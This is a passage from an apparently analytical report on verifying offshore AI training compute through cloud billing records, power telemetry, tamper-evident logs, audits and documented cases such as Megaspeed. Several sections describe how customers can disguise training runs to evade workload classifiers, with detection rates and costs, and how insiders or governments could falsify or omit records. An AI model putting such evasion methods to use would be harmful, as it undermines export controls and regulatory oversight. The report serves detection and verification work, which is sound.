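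A larger run is probably easier to recognise. A single accelerator does not exchange results with others, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed one chip's power by only about 0.4 per cent. In a large synchronous run, power drops by nearer 30 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised jobs that used several accelerators, a better result than for many single-chip disguises. However, eight accelerators to 10,000 is a long extrapolation, and outside researchers cannot easily check it because measurements from whole facilities are mostly proprietary.

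The method also works less well when the provider's readings are infrequent or averaged. In the simulated data centre, the power meter had to take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, the method detected only about a third of the training periods. Averaging the power over a full second reduced detection about as much, because each average covered roughly one whole cycle. One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari because they had nine different measurements from inside the chip.

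Old records may therefore be much less useful than live ones. If a provider keeps only one average per minute, an investigator can still see that the machines were busy but cannot recover the rhythm. A cloud company could afford to store the full detail. Nine readings a second from 10,000 accelerators over 60 days come to about 470 billion numbers, or roughly two terabytes before compression at four bytes each. But the company may have no business reason to keep them after the job ends.

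### When few of the large jobs are reportable

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year, of which ten are reportable training runs and, for simplicity, the other 990 are all inference or non-AI work. If each job's result is as reliable as one of Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second judgements, the provider will flag nearly all ten runs, but also about 30 of the other jobs.

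The provider could first use billing records to discard every job too small to reach the threshold. If this left 50 candidates, including the 10 reportable runs, the classifier would do far better.

| Jobs checked | Error rates | Reportable runs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | As in Rahman and Tajdari | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25 per cent |
| All 1,000 | 5 per cent for both groups | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16 per cent |
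| 50 large enough | As in Rahman and Tajdari | 9.9 | 1.2 | 89 per cent |
| 50 large enough | 5 per cent for both groups | 9.5 | 2.0 | 83 per cent |

In the original experiment 97 per cent of the flags were right, but 62 per cent of the runs were training. The example is also easier than real cases, because many of the 990 jobs would be training runs below the legal threshold. Even a perfect classifier would correctly flag those as training, so the provider needs the compute estimate to separate them from runs above the threshold.

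Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. Two mistakes among 50 jobs seem tolerable if a flag leads the provider to ask the customer for an explanation, but not if it leads straight to a suspended account.

Another complication is that the published error rates apply to short periods, while a provider has to judge jobs that last for weeks. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds. At a 3.06 per cent error rate, an ordinary inference job would look like training in about 88 of them, so a provider that acted on any single period would end up flagging everyone. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare, but at that rate 10,000 accelerators watched separately would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. (One alarm is a thin basis for a rate, so this is only a rough illustration.)

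Combining evidence over time and across machines should remove many of these errors. Kimpson and colleagues accumulated the results of successive five-minute periods over a day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method produced three false alarms. At that rate, checking the 990 other jobs for one day each would give one or two false flags instead of 30.

If a job always resembles training, even a month of data does not help a provider tell the two apart. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk inference, such as running a model through a large set of test questions, may repeat the same calculations and transfers in a cycle similar to that of training. A group of servers that only reads incoming prompts may do the same.

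### Training that contains inference

Reinforcement learning could make training even harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the first model's parameters to favour the higher-scoring attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so a provider could see a great deal of inference during a training run.

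Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their categories of work. Their nearest examples are jobs that mixed training with larger amounts of inference, and jobs in which a model continued training while it answered requests. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs identified 52 to 60 per cent of these mixed jobs as training. After the researchers added other disguised jobs to its training data, it identified 87 to 100 per cent of jobs from the mixed types that were not in that data. This is encouraging, but the mixed jobs were small, and a large reinforcement-learning run may be organised quite differently.

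If the developer alternates the two kinds of work on the same machines, the usual training rhythm should come and go. If the two run on separate machines, the provider might see a large group that looks like an inference service and a smaller group that looks like training. The smaller group would have to send new parameters to the larger one at intervals. The larger group might also have little internet traffic, which would be odd for a public service. Network records could be the best clue when the machines are separate, though the 2026 experiments did not test this.

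An auditor could correctly classify work as inference and still get the legal total wrong. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning would probably count as private training data, and the European Commission includes the compute used to generate such data in a model's compute. An auditor who subtracted it as inference would then underestimate the total.

### The price of disguise

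Customers can disguise a training job, but this wastes computing. In small experiments on one accelerator, Gargiulo and Kulp found that several disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A customer would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours to process the same amount of training data.

Some disguises work. Rahman and Tajdari caught only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest ones, which they had designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, so a provider that keeps testing its own system has an advantage over one that installs a classifier and leaves it alone. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise still hid 13 per cent of runs after a day of observation. On a small language model, that disguise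 required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

Nobody has shown that the same penalty applies to a very large model. If it did, disguising the telemetry of the $350 million run that Heim and Egan described would add about $325 million to its cost. It would also nearly double the accelerator-hours billed, making the run more conspicuous in the billing records.

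## How hard the records are to falsify

A billing error that favors a cloud provider normally costs its customer money, and vice versa, so each has a reason to catch the other falsifying records. A hidden training run can remove that protection, because both may prefer records that show less computing than took place. An investigator therefore has to ask who could have changed a record, what they would gain, and who else holds a copy.

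### The customer

A customer can edit the cost files it has downloaded, but it cannot normally access the provider's own ledger. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find billing data "highly difficult or impossible" to alter, but they did not test this.

Metering systems make mistakes. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found bugs in EC2, Amazon's machine-rental service, that gave customers free processor time. A fault like that could go unnoticed on a few machines. But if a customer held 10,000 accelerators for two months without paying, the provider would lose a great deal of capacity and income, and would presumably investigate.

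A customer backed by a government's hackers is a more serious exception. Heim and colleagues consider ordinary cloud security almost certainly inadequate against such groups. They were writing about model theft, but hackers who could steal a model might also get into a billing system. They would then have to alter the usage lines, invoices, scheduling records and revenue accounts, and keep them consistent with each other month after month. Falsifying the records this way seems highly difficult but not impossible. This judgement also assumes an honest provider, because a customer whose provider colludes doesn't need to break in.

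Bare-metal customers have more influence over telemetry. According to Saleh K., even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The provider could still notice if the counters showed an idle chip while the server drew full power.

### Staff at the foreign site

Local technicians probably have little access to the central billing ledger, but they install and repair the machines and maintain the power meters and network switches. A bribed or threatened technician could misreport which machines are working or tamper with a meter. Head office might notice if one site reported far more broken machines than the others, or if its orders for spare parts did not match its repairs. These comparisons are weaker in a partner-operated region, where a local company may run the customer accounts as well as the building.

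### The provider's head office

A cloud provider's head office has access to all the provider's records, but it has good reasons to keep them accurate, since it wants to be paid and its investors rely on its accounts. To have a motive to falsify them, it would need to gain something worth more than the bill, such as a higher value for a large stake in the developer. Heim and colleagues compare a developer that supplies its own computing to a corporation that runs its own bank, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. They also propose licences for cloud providers and a registry that tracks sales of advanced chips.

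If only the provider is lying, the customer's invoices can expose the lie. If the customer is lying too, the evidence has to come from employees or from companies outside the scheme, such as the chip maker, the bank and the electricity supplier. Falsifying records on this scale would require help from engineers and billing staff, any of whom might reveal it.

### The host government

A host government that wants to protect a national AI project or a military customer could order local staff to change records or keep inspectors out, and it may own the electricity company. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens and companies to assist intelligence work when directed. A government has less power over records that another country already holds. Usage data that head office receives every day are therefore better evidence than a file the foreign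 site sends after an investigation begins.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect changes to old records. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. A simple hash-chained log works like this:

1. The metering software writes an entry, such as "account 417, eight accelerators, 14:00 to 15:00".
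2. It calculates a hash from that entry and the previous hash, which links the two.
3. The provider signs the latest hash and gives it to an outside auditor.
4. Later, the auditor recalculates the chain. If anyone has changed, removed or inserted an earlier entry, the result will not match the signed hash.

Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor has to go through every entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash covers the whole log. To prove that one entry is present, the provider supplies that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a log of 80 million entries, this proof took 3 kilobytes, whereas a chain might have required 800 megabytes. The provider can also prove that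 today's log contains everything in last month's log, in the same order.

Crosby and Wallach's design assumes that the company keeping the log may be entirely dishonest, but it needs at least one honest auditor, and the signed hashes have to reach the auditors promptly. It also assumes that whoever submits an entry follows the procedure correctly at that moment. A cloud provider runs both the metering software and the log, so it could omit a cluster from the beginning and keep a perfect log of everything else. The design is much better at stopping a provider from rewriting June's records when a regulator asks for them in December.

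Speed is not much of an obstacle for billing. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures. Hourly entries for the 2,000 machines in the earlier Brazilian invoice would total 48,000 a day, which the slower version could process in under half a minute.

The method is widely used elsewhere. Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses this kind of tree (Nordberg 2014, *Auditable logs?*). AWS offers customers a related feature in CloudTrail, its log of actions in an account, where signed hourly files form a chain. AWS makes the signatures itself, so the chain protects customers against tampering by intruders better than it protects regulators against tampering by AWS. No large provider has publicly said that it gives outside auditors signed hashes of its accelerator metering.

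### Meters that both sides can trust

Tamper-evident logs do not help if the original measurement is false. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud*, from 2011, observed that cloud providers measured usage themselves and that customers had no equivalent of the trusted meters used for gas and electricity. The same year, Sekar and Maniatis proposed "verifiable resource accounting", in which a customer should be able to check that its programs consumed what it paid for and that an agreed policy justified the consumption.

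ALIBI, a 2013 system, put a monitor beneath the provider's ordinary software to observe how much memory and processor time each customer's virtual machine received. A security chip called a trusted platform module let outsiders check which monitor was running. ALIBI required trust in the monitor and the hardware, but not in the provider's management software. Tople and colleagues object that the monitor included the entire Linux kernel, which is a huge amount of code to check for flaws.

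*THEMIS* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2013) uses a third party, a "cloud notary authority", to supervise each billing transaction and produce evidence that binds both the customer and the provider, so neither can later deny the transaction. A transaction took 4.89 milliseconds on average, compared with 82.51 for one based on conventional public-key certificates. The notary can settle a dispute about a bill, but no dispute arises if both parties submit the same false figure.

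Tople and colleagues built a system that measures usage from inside the customer's program. It uses Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program from the operating system. A compiler adds the metering code and isolates it from the customer's own code, and a checker confirms this before the job starts. When the job ends, the system produces a protected usage record, which a separate program checks against the agreed terms. The metering slowed programs by an average of 3.62 per cent compared with SGX programs without it, and its measurements closely matched those of the operating system's own tool.

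This design also detects when a provider inflates the work itself, for example by running the same job twice or repeatedly crashing and restarting it. A meter would correctly count all the extra use, so the system tracks what the customer asked for. It assumes that the provider and customer will not collude, which is sensible for a billing dispute but a poor assumption for a hidden training run.

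*S-FaaS* (2018) used SGX to measure the compute time, memory and network traffic of small programs that customers submit to a cloud service, again so that both sides could trust the result. Neither SGX system measures accelerator use.

A newer design, described in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), checks more directly for missing records. It covers bills for using language models, where a broker may pass each request to another company. The broker and the company running the model both sign a record when the company accepts a request. Either can send its copy straight to the auditor, who then requires exactly one billing receipt for each accepted request. If the broker leaves out a receipt, the auditor can detect the omission from the other company's copy. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries in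 a test.

Providers could adapt the idea to accelerator rentals by having both parties sign each assignment of machines. An employee with a copy of the signed record, or a customer later in dispute with the provider, could then reveal a cluster omitted from the records. But Du and colleagues' guarantee covers only evidence that reaches the auditor, who cannot know a record exists if both signers withhold it.

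The obvious place to meter training compute is the accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that count clock cycles or other signs of computation, ideally within a protected part of the hardware. The H100 already has such a protected area, but Ansari believes that using it to verify claims about training still requires research and development. One of his reasons, taken from an older source, is that the protection does not cover jobs that run on several accelerators. Nvidia has since introduced it for servers with several accelerators, but a reportable run would need a trustworthy total from thousands of accelerators.

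Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Saleh K. describes cheap, practical attacks on Nvidia's protection and notes that the company does not intend it to stop advanced physical attacks. A colluding data-centre operator would have the machines for months. No large provider has announced that it uses any of these systems to meter accelerators for outside verification.

### What auditors test

Auditors already examine cloud providers, but for other purposes. A financial auditor compares samples of invoices with contracts and payments, and tests the controls on how the provider turns usage into revenue. At large US-listed companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls over financial reporting.

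Financial audits concentrate on errors big enough to mislead investors. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, which would be $1.5 billion for a provider earning $30 billion a year before tax. That is more than four times the cost of the training run that Heim and Egan described, which was $350 million. Auditors do test smaller amounts, but accounts can give investors a fair picture and still omit a training run. Total revenue can also be correct when the records give the wrong location or type of machine.

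Providers also commission service-organisation reports under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants:

| Report | What the auditor examines | Use for compute records |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls at a supplier that affect its customers' financial statements | Can cover billing and metering, if the provider includes them |
| SOC 2 | Security and, optionally, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Processing integrity is the most relevant, since it covers complete and accurate processing |

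Either report can be Type 1, which assesses the design of the controls on one date, or Type 2, which also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Type 2 is more useful here. A regulator should check that the report covers the metering system and the foreign region, and whether it leaves out a local partner. Providers normally share the full reports only in confidence, so the public can't easily see which providers have had their accelerator metering tested.

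A clean SOC report is good evidence that ordinary staff cannot secretly edit a bill. It is weaker evidence about senior managers, who may be able to override the controls. Auditing standards treat such overrides as a risk at every company. The auditor also does not count arithmetic operations or determine whether a customer was training a model.

### How an omitted cluster would surface

An investigator who suspects collusion can compare the provider's records with the number of chips on site, the money that changed hands and the electricity the site used. Suppose a foreign data centre has 20,000 H100s, according to the chip maker's sales records and a physical inspection. The site therefore had 14.4 million accelerator-hours available in June. The provider's records account for fewer:

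| Use in June | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Rented to customers | 9,000,000 |
| Provider's own work | 720,000 |
| Switched off for repair | 720,000 |
| Idle | 1,080,000 |
| **Total in the records** | **11,520,000** |
| Available at the site | 14,400,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **2,880,000** |

The missing hours are equivalent to 4,000 accelerators running all month. If these were H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they could have performed 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Three such months would total about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU figure.

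If the provider claims that the 4,000 accelerators were idle, the hours still add up, so the investigator needs another check, such as the site's electricity use. This example assumes that each accelerator, with its share of the server, draws 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.3 when idle, and that cooling and other equipment add 20 per cent. If the claim is true, the site should have used about 15.4 gigawatt-hours in June, whereas the electricity meter would show about 18.5, a fifth more, if the 4,000 were training.

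A gap that large would be hard to explain away, but a smaller one might be explained by an error in the estimate. If the estimate of busy machines' power use were 10 per cent too low, that alone would account for 1.4 gigawatt-hours, as much as 1,800 hidden accelerators would use. At the same utilisation, those accelerators would need about six months to reach 10^25 operations. The investigator could improve the estimate by measuring the power of a few servers, or by comparing several months with different levels of declared use.

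An investigator can check payments without relying on the site. At Heim and Egan's price of $5 an hour, the missing time in June would cost $14.4 million. The investigator would compare invoices with bank transfers, and both with the provider's revenue ledger, looking for payments that have no matching usage. If nobody paid, the free service would itself need explaining. Free use is most plausible when the provider and the developer belong to the same corporate group or one has invested in the other. Collusion is also most likely in those cases, so the payment check is weakest there.

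Saleh K. proposes measuring response times, which could help check whether a supposedly idle chip is really idle. An outside computer sends the chip a newly generated calculation, such as a large matrix multiplication, and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer should be late. The method uses extra power and cannot show what the chip was doing before the test.

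The value of comparing a provider's records with outside figures depends on who supplies those figures. If the host government controls the electricity company, a meter reading that matches the records adds little evidence that they are accurate. The government would find it harder to change the chip count if the manufacturer is in another country. However, machines can be moved after delivery, which is one reason to inspect the site as well as check the sales record.

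### Whether a court would accept the records

Courts often distrust written statements by people who are not there to answer questions. Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records if:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
- the business kept it as part of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice;
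- the custodian of the records or another qualified witness confirms this in testimony or a written certificate;
- the opposing side does not show that the source or the way the business prepared the record makes it untrustworthy.

Hourly billing lines should meet these conditions fairly easily. Many US courts also hold that figures a machine produces without human input are not statements by a person in the first place. The party using the records then has to show that the system produces accurate results. Google Cloud adds corrections and leaves the original lines in place, which would help because the court could see what changed.

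A spreadsheet that the provider prepares for an investigation may not qualify as a business record, because it is not made in the ordinary course of business. The underlying logs may still qualify, and the rules of evidence allow a summary when the originals are too large to examine in court. An expert would normally have to explain the conversion from accelerator-hours to operations, and the other side could question the expert about utilisation and number formats. Regulators that decide cases themselves usually have more freedom over what evidence they accept, but they still have to persuade a court if the company appeals.

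A court can admit a record that is inaccurate. English courts long presumed that computers worked correctly, and prosecutors used figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls, and that employees of Fujitsu, its supplier, had been able to change branch accounts without the branches knowing. A court that receives a cloud company's metering data should therefore ask for error reports and a list of who could edit the entries, as well as the bill.

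### When the detailed records disappear

Much of the telemetry may be gone by the time anyone suspects a hidden training run. Heim and colleagues found that providers generally keep records for as long as the law or their own business requires. Tax and accounting rules usually require providers to keep invoices for years, but not second-by-second power readings. The major providers do not publish how long they keep their internal accelerator telemetry.

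CloudWatch, the monitoring service that AWS sells to customers, keeps less detail as data ages. On its standard schedule, it keeps sub-minute readings for three hours, one-minute readings for 15 days, five-minute readings for 63 days and hourly readings for 455 days. Suppose a provider kept its own telemetry on the same schedule and a training run lasted 90 days. An investigator arriving on the last day would find one-minute readings, already too coarse to show the training rhythm, for only the final 15 days of the run. Six months later, only hourly averages would remain.

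Routine deletion also makes deliberate deletion harder to recognise. Crosby and Wallach partly address this with a log that can discard old entries under an agreed rule and still provide proof that nobody removed anything the rule protected. A provider could also save a short summary of each large job, with its daily energy use and classification result, before deleting the raw readings. These summaries would take very little storage, but a later investigator could not use them to repeat the classification with a better method.

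In US civil cases, a company can face sanctions for losing electronic records it should have preserved. But under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that the lost data were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Ordinary deletion before anyone asked for the records would rarely show that intent. An investigator who wants detailed telemetry therefore has to send the provider a preservation request during the training run or very soon afterwards. At that point, the investigator may know only that one customer has rented an unusually large cluster.

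## Documented cases of provider records and offshore AI computing

Most public attempts to find out who used AI computing abroad have started with journalists, officials or leaked documents. In one case, though, Microsoft searched its own business records on a cloud customer, Israel's Ministry of Defence, and published some of what it found.

### Microsoft's review of an Israeli customer

The dispute was about stored recordings of phone calls and Microsoft's ready-made AI services, not a training run. It is relevant here because Microsoft, a US company, had to establish what an Israeli customer was doing on machines in the Netherlands without opening the customer's files.

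Microsoft looked into the ministry's use of its technology twice. The first time, the company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. Microsoft announced in May that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service, or that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025).

On 6 August, The Guardian reported claims by several people that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

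Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees the result of the review on 25 September. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) lists the records the reviewers used: financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, "among other records". The reviewers found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including information about the ministry's "consumption of Azure storage capacity in the Netherlands" and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

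Microsoft could therefore identify the customer, the country and the kind of service from its business records, and it trusted them enough to cut off services to a government. The word "consumption" suggests metered use, but Smith did not explain whether the information came from the billing system, a contract or an email. The case is good evidence that a provider's head office can learn about use at a foreign site, but weaker evidence that billing records alone would reveal it.

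Microsoft did not publish any quantities. Its statements do not give the amount of storage or the dates of use, and they contain no figure to compare with the Associated Press's earlier finding, carried by Fortune, that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The campaign group Access Now also complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which were still running.

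The reviewers did not look at the stored data, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access. The business records therefore supported the claim that the ministry stored data in the Netherlands, but it was The Guardian's sources who said the data were intercepted phone calls. In a training case, a provider might similarly confirm that a customer held 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia but still need a witness to say which model the customer trained on them.

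Microsoft also could not see some of the ministry's computing at all, because it has no access to how customers use its software on their own servers and because other providers supply the ministry's government cloud.

The first review found no violation, although Microsoft presumably already held many of the relevant records in May. That review addressed broad concerns about harm in Gaza, which a storage bill would not settle. The Guardian then gave the company a particular unit and a particular use to look for. A provider can hold useful records and still honestly report finding no violation because nobody has told it what to search for.

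According to a Guardian article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Even after a customer moves its files this quickly, the provider would still have the record of past use.

Covington later finished its work, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that the factual findings had not changed. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) dates the announcement to 4 June 2026. Outsiders still have only Microsoft's account of its own records. That account is fairly credible, since it contradicted what the company had said in May and lost it business with an important customer.

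As one follow-up step, Microsoft is reviewing how it manages security clearances for staff in some countries outside the United States. The report gives no reason for the review, but local employees with clearances may know things about a government customer that they cannot lawfully tell head office.

### Chinese tender documents

In 2024, Reuters used buyers' records to investigate whether Chinese state-linked bodies were using foreign clouds to reach US chips that they could not import. It reviewed more than 50 tender documents on public Chinese databases, in which public bodies announce what they want to buy and, later, who will supply it. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which carried the report, reported that at least 11 entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS, and all four went through Chinese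 intermediaries.

The tenders name the end customer, the fact most likely to be missing from AWS's account records when a reseller is involved. They contain much less information about compute. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to servers containing Nvidia A100 and H100 accelerators. It bought the account through Yunda Technology and did not specify the project.

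The price rules out a large training run on that account. At the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed, $28,000 would buy 5,600 accelerator-hours. Even with H100s running at full 16-bit speed throughout, the university could have performed only about 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-hundredth of the EU's 10^25 figure. To reach 10^25 operations for $28,000, it would have had to rent H100s for about one cent an hour.

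In another, much larger tender, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought 500 cloud servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 accelerators in total. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second and 35 per cent utilisation, they would take almost nine months to perform 10^25 operations. A billing record would show how long the servers were rented, but Reuters did not report how long the institute wanted them for, so the total number of operations could be well above or below the threshold.

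The servers the institute rented may have been in China, since some A100s arrived there before the US restricted their export. Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management won the contract, but the procurement document did not name the cloud provider, and Reuters could not identify it.

A tender also shows only what a buyer intended. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, announced that it would spend 184,000 yuan on AWS computing for its language model, GeoGPT, because Alibaba could not supply enough. The lab later told Reuters that it had not made the purchase, but Reuters could not verify this. AWS could presumably have checked its own records, at least under the intermediary's name, but it told Reuters only that it complied with US law. Renting chips through the cloud did not break US export rules at the time, so AWS had little reason to investigate.

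Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for a generative AI platform. Customers who buy tokens are normally paying to use a finished model, so the purchase was probably for inference rather than training.

### Chinese models and South-East Asian data centres

Those tenders were mostly for small sums. Since late 2025, reporters have described China's leading AI developers training their main models on a much larger scale in rented data centres in South-East Asia.

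The Financial Times reported, according to TechSpot, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The move offshore had sped up since April 2025, when the US tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The developers leased capacity from non-Chinese companies that owned and ran the sites. They trained only part of Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models there, so even perfect records from one site might not cover a whole training run.

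This account comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge of the arrangements, and TechSpot mentions no usage records. The sources may well be right, since they also described DeepSeek as an exception that had bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans to train at home, and that distinction suggests some knowledge of the industry. But outsiders can't convert "portions" of a training run into a number of operations.

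Chinese companies increasingly run their finished models on domestic chips and want Nvidia hardware mainly for training, according to TechSpot. If so, a job on a large cluster that a Chinese developer leases in Malaysia is more likely to be training than the average large cloud job, so a workload classifier that identifies training there is more likely to be correct.

Some on-the-record evidence followed in November 2026, after the US restricted remote access through data centres in third countries. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quoted Tencent's president, Martin Lau, on an earnings call. He said that advanced computing would become less available to everyone in China, however long ago they had begun leasing or building capacity abroad, and that training Tencent's next models would probably be delayed,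 but he gave no amounts. This is close to an admission that Tencent relied on overseas machines for training, and a company president has good reason to be careful about what he tells investors.

The same report cited an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access to overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The estimate was made before the new rule, and it is a forecast of capacity that does not measure actual use.

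### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI brought out in July 2026, came close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models in benchmark tests. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers containing GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow companies to sell to Chinese firms. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

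Kratsios made two separate claims. If Moonshot rented GB300s in Thailand, whoever ran them should have billing and scheduling records. If it acquired servers and took them to China, no foreign cloud company would have a record of their use. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) described a suspicion similar to the second claim, that a Thai company had helped smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, with Alibaba among the final customers.

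Kratsios's use of "likely" suggests he was confident that Moonshot had gained access to the chips but was inferring what it did with them. His claim, as reported, does not give the number of chips, any dates or the name of the party in Thailand. The public cannot tell whether it came from intelligence, an informant or a provider's records.

A few days later, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that polices chip exports, began reviewing how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia hardware overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the review. Officials were drawing up two lists, one of countries with black markets that move chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was then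 legal, and it was unclear whether BIS had any power over cloud contracts.

A list of countries is an early step. Officials could compile one from trade data, company announcements and intelligence without seeing any usage records. It would not identify a customer or the size of a training run, but it might help them decide where to request records that would.

### Megaspeed

The most detailed public documents so far concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. US officials suspect it of helping Chinese companies get round export controls. That could mean sending chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely, and proving each would require different evidence.

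The suspicion became public in October 2025, when The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating the company. The newspaper relied on more than six anonymous sources, including current and former officials, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025), published by Investing.com. Senator Cotton's office (2025) soon wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for action, but the letter cited press reports, so it isn't separate evidence. Cherney reported that Singapore's police had confirmed to Reuters they were investigating suspected breaches of Singapore's laws. The US investigation later passed to the Justice Department, according to The New York Times.

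Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a company statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed it over six months and found no evidence of illicit chip transfers. Nvidia has also said that it found no diversion. Even if Megaspeed describes these inspections accurately, they mainly show whether the hardware was moved. Counting the chips in a Malaysian data centre doesn't show whether the person using them is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou.

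Crypto News Navigator relayed a December 2025 report that Megaspeed had imported far more AI chips than its usage data could explain. This resembles the comparison described earlier between chips on site and recorded hours. An unexplained gap is a sensible reason to investigate, but it does not prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in storage or waiting for a data centre to open, or the usage data could have been incomplete.

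Company filings have helped to show who was behind Megaspeed. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced financing between Alibaba and Megaspeed through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. Such filings could help a provider identify who is behind a misleading account name, but they do not show what the machines were used for.

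On 23 November 2026, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, over the possible diversion of advanced computing equipment. Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US rules. A blacklisting reflects official concern and is not a court's finding.

Reuters then saw Megaspeed's internal records. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the figure is in Singapore dollars) describes records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They cover equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, and include US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the US restricts from export to China. Megaspeed rents out computing, so these are a cloud provider's records, and they come closer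 than those in any of the other cases to the evidence an investigator would want.

Two entries involve Apex: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power, which suggests that Apex wanted to rent the machines rather than buy them.

Both entries work out at about $3.45 million per system, a price that fits a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators much better than a single server with eight. The report does not specify the model, so the table gives a rough estimate of the 440 systems' capacity for each possibility, assuming a dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second per accelerator and 35 per cent utilisation.

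| Accelerators per system | Accelerators in 440 systems | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 72 (more likely) | 31,680 | About 4 days |
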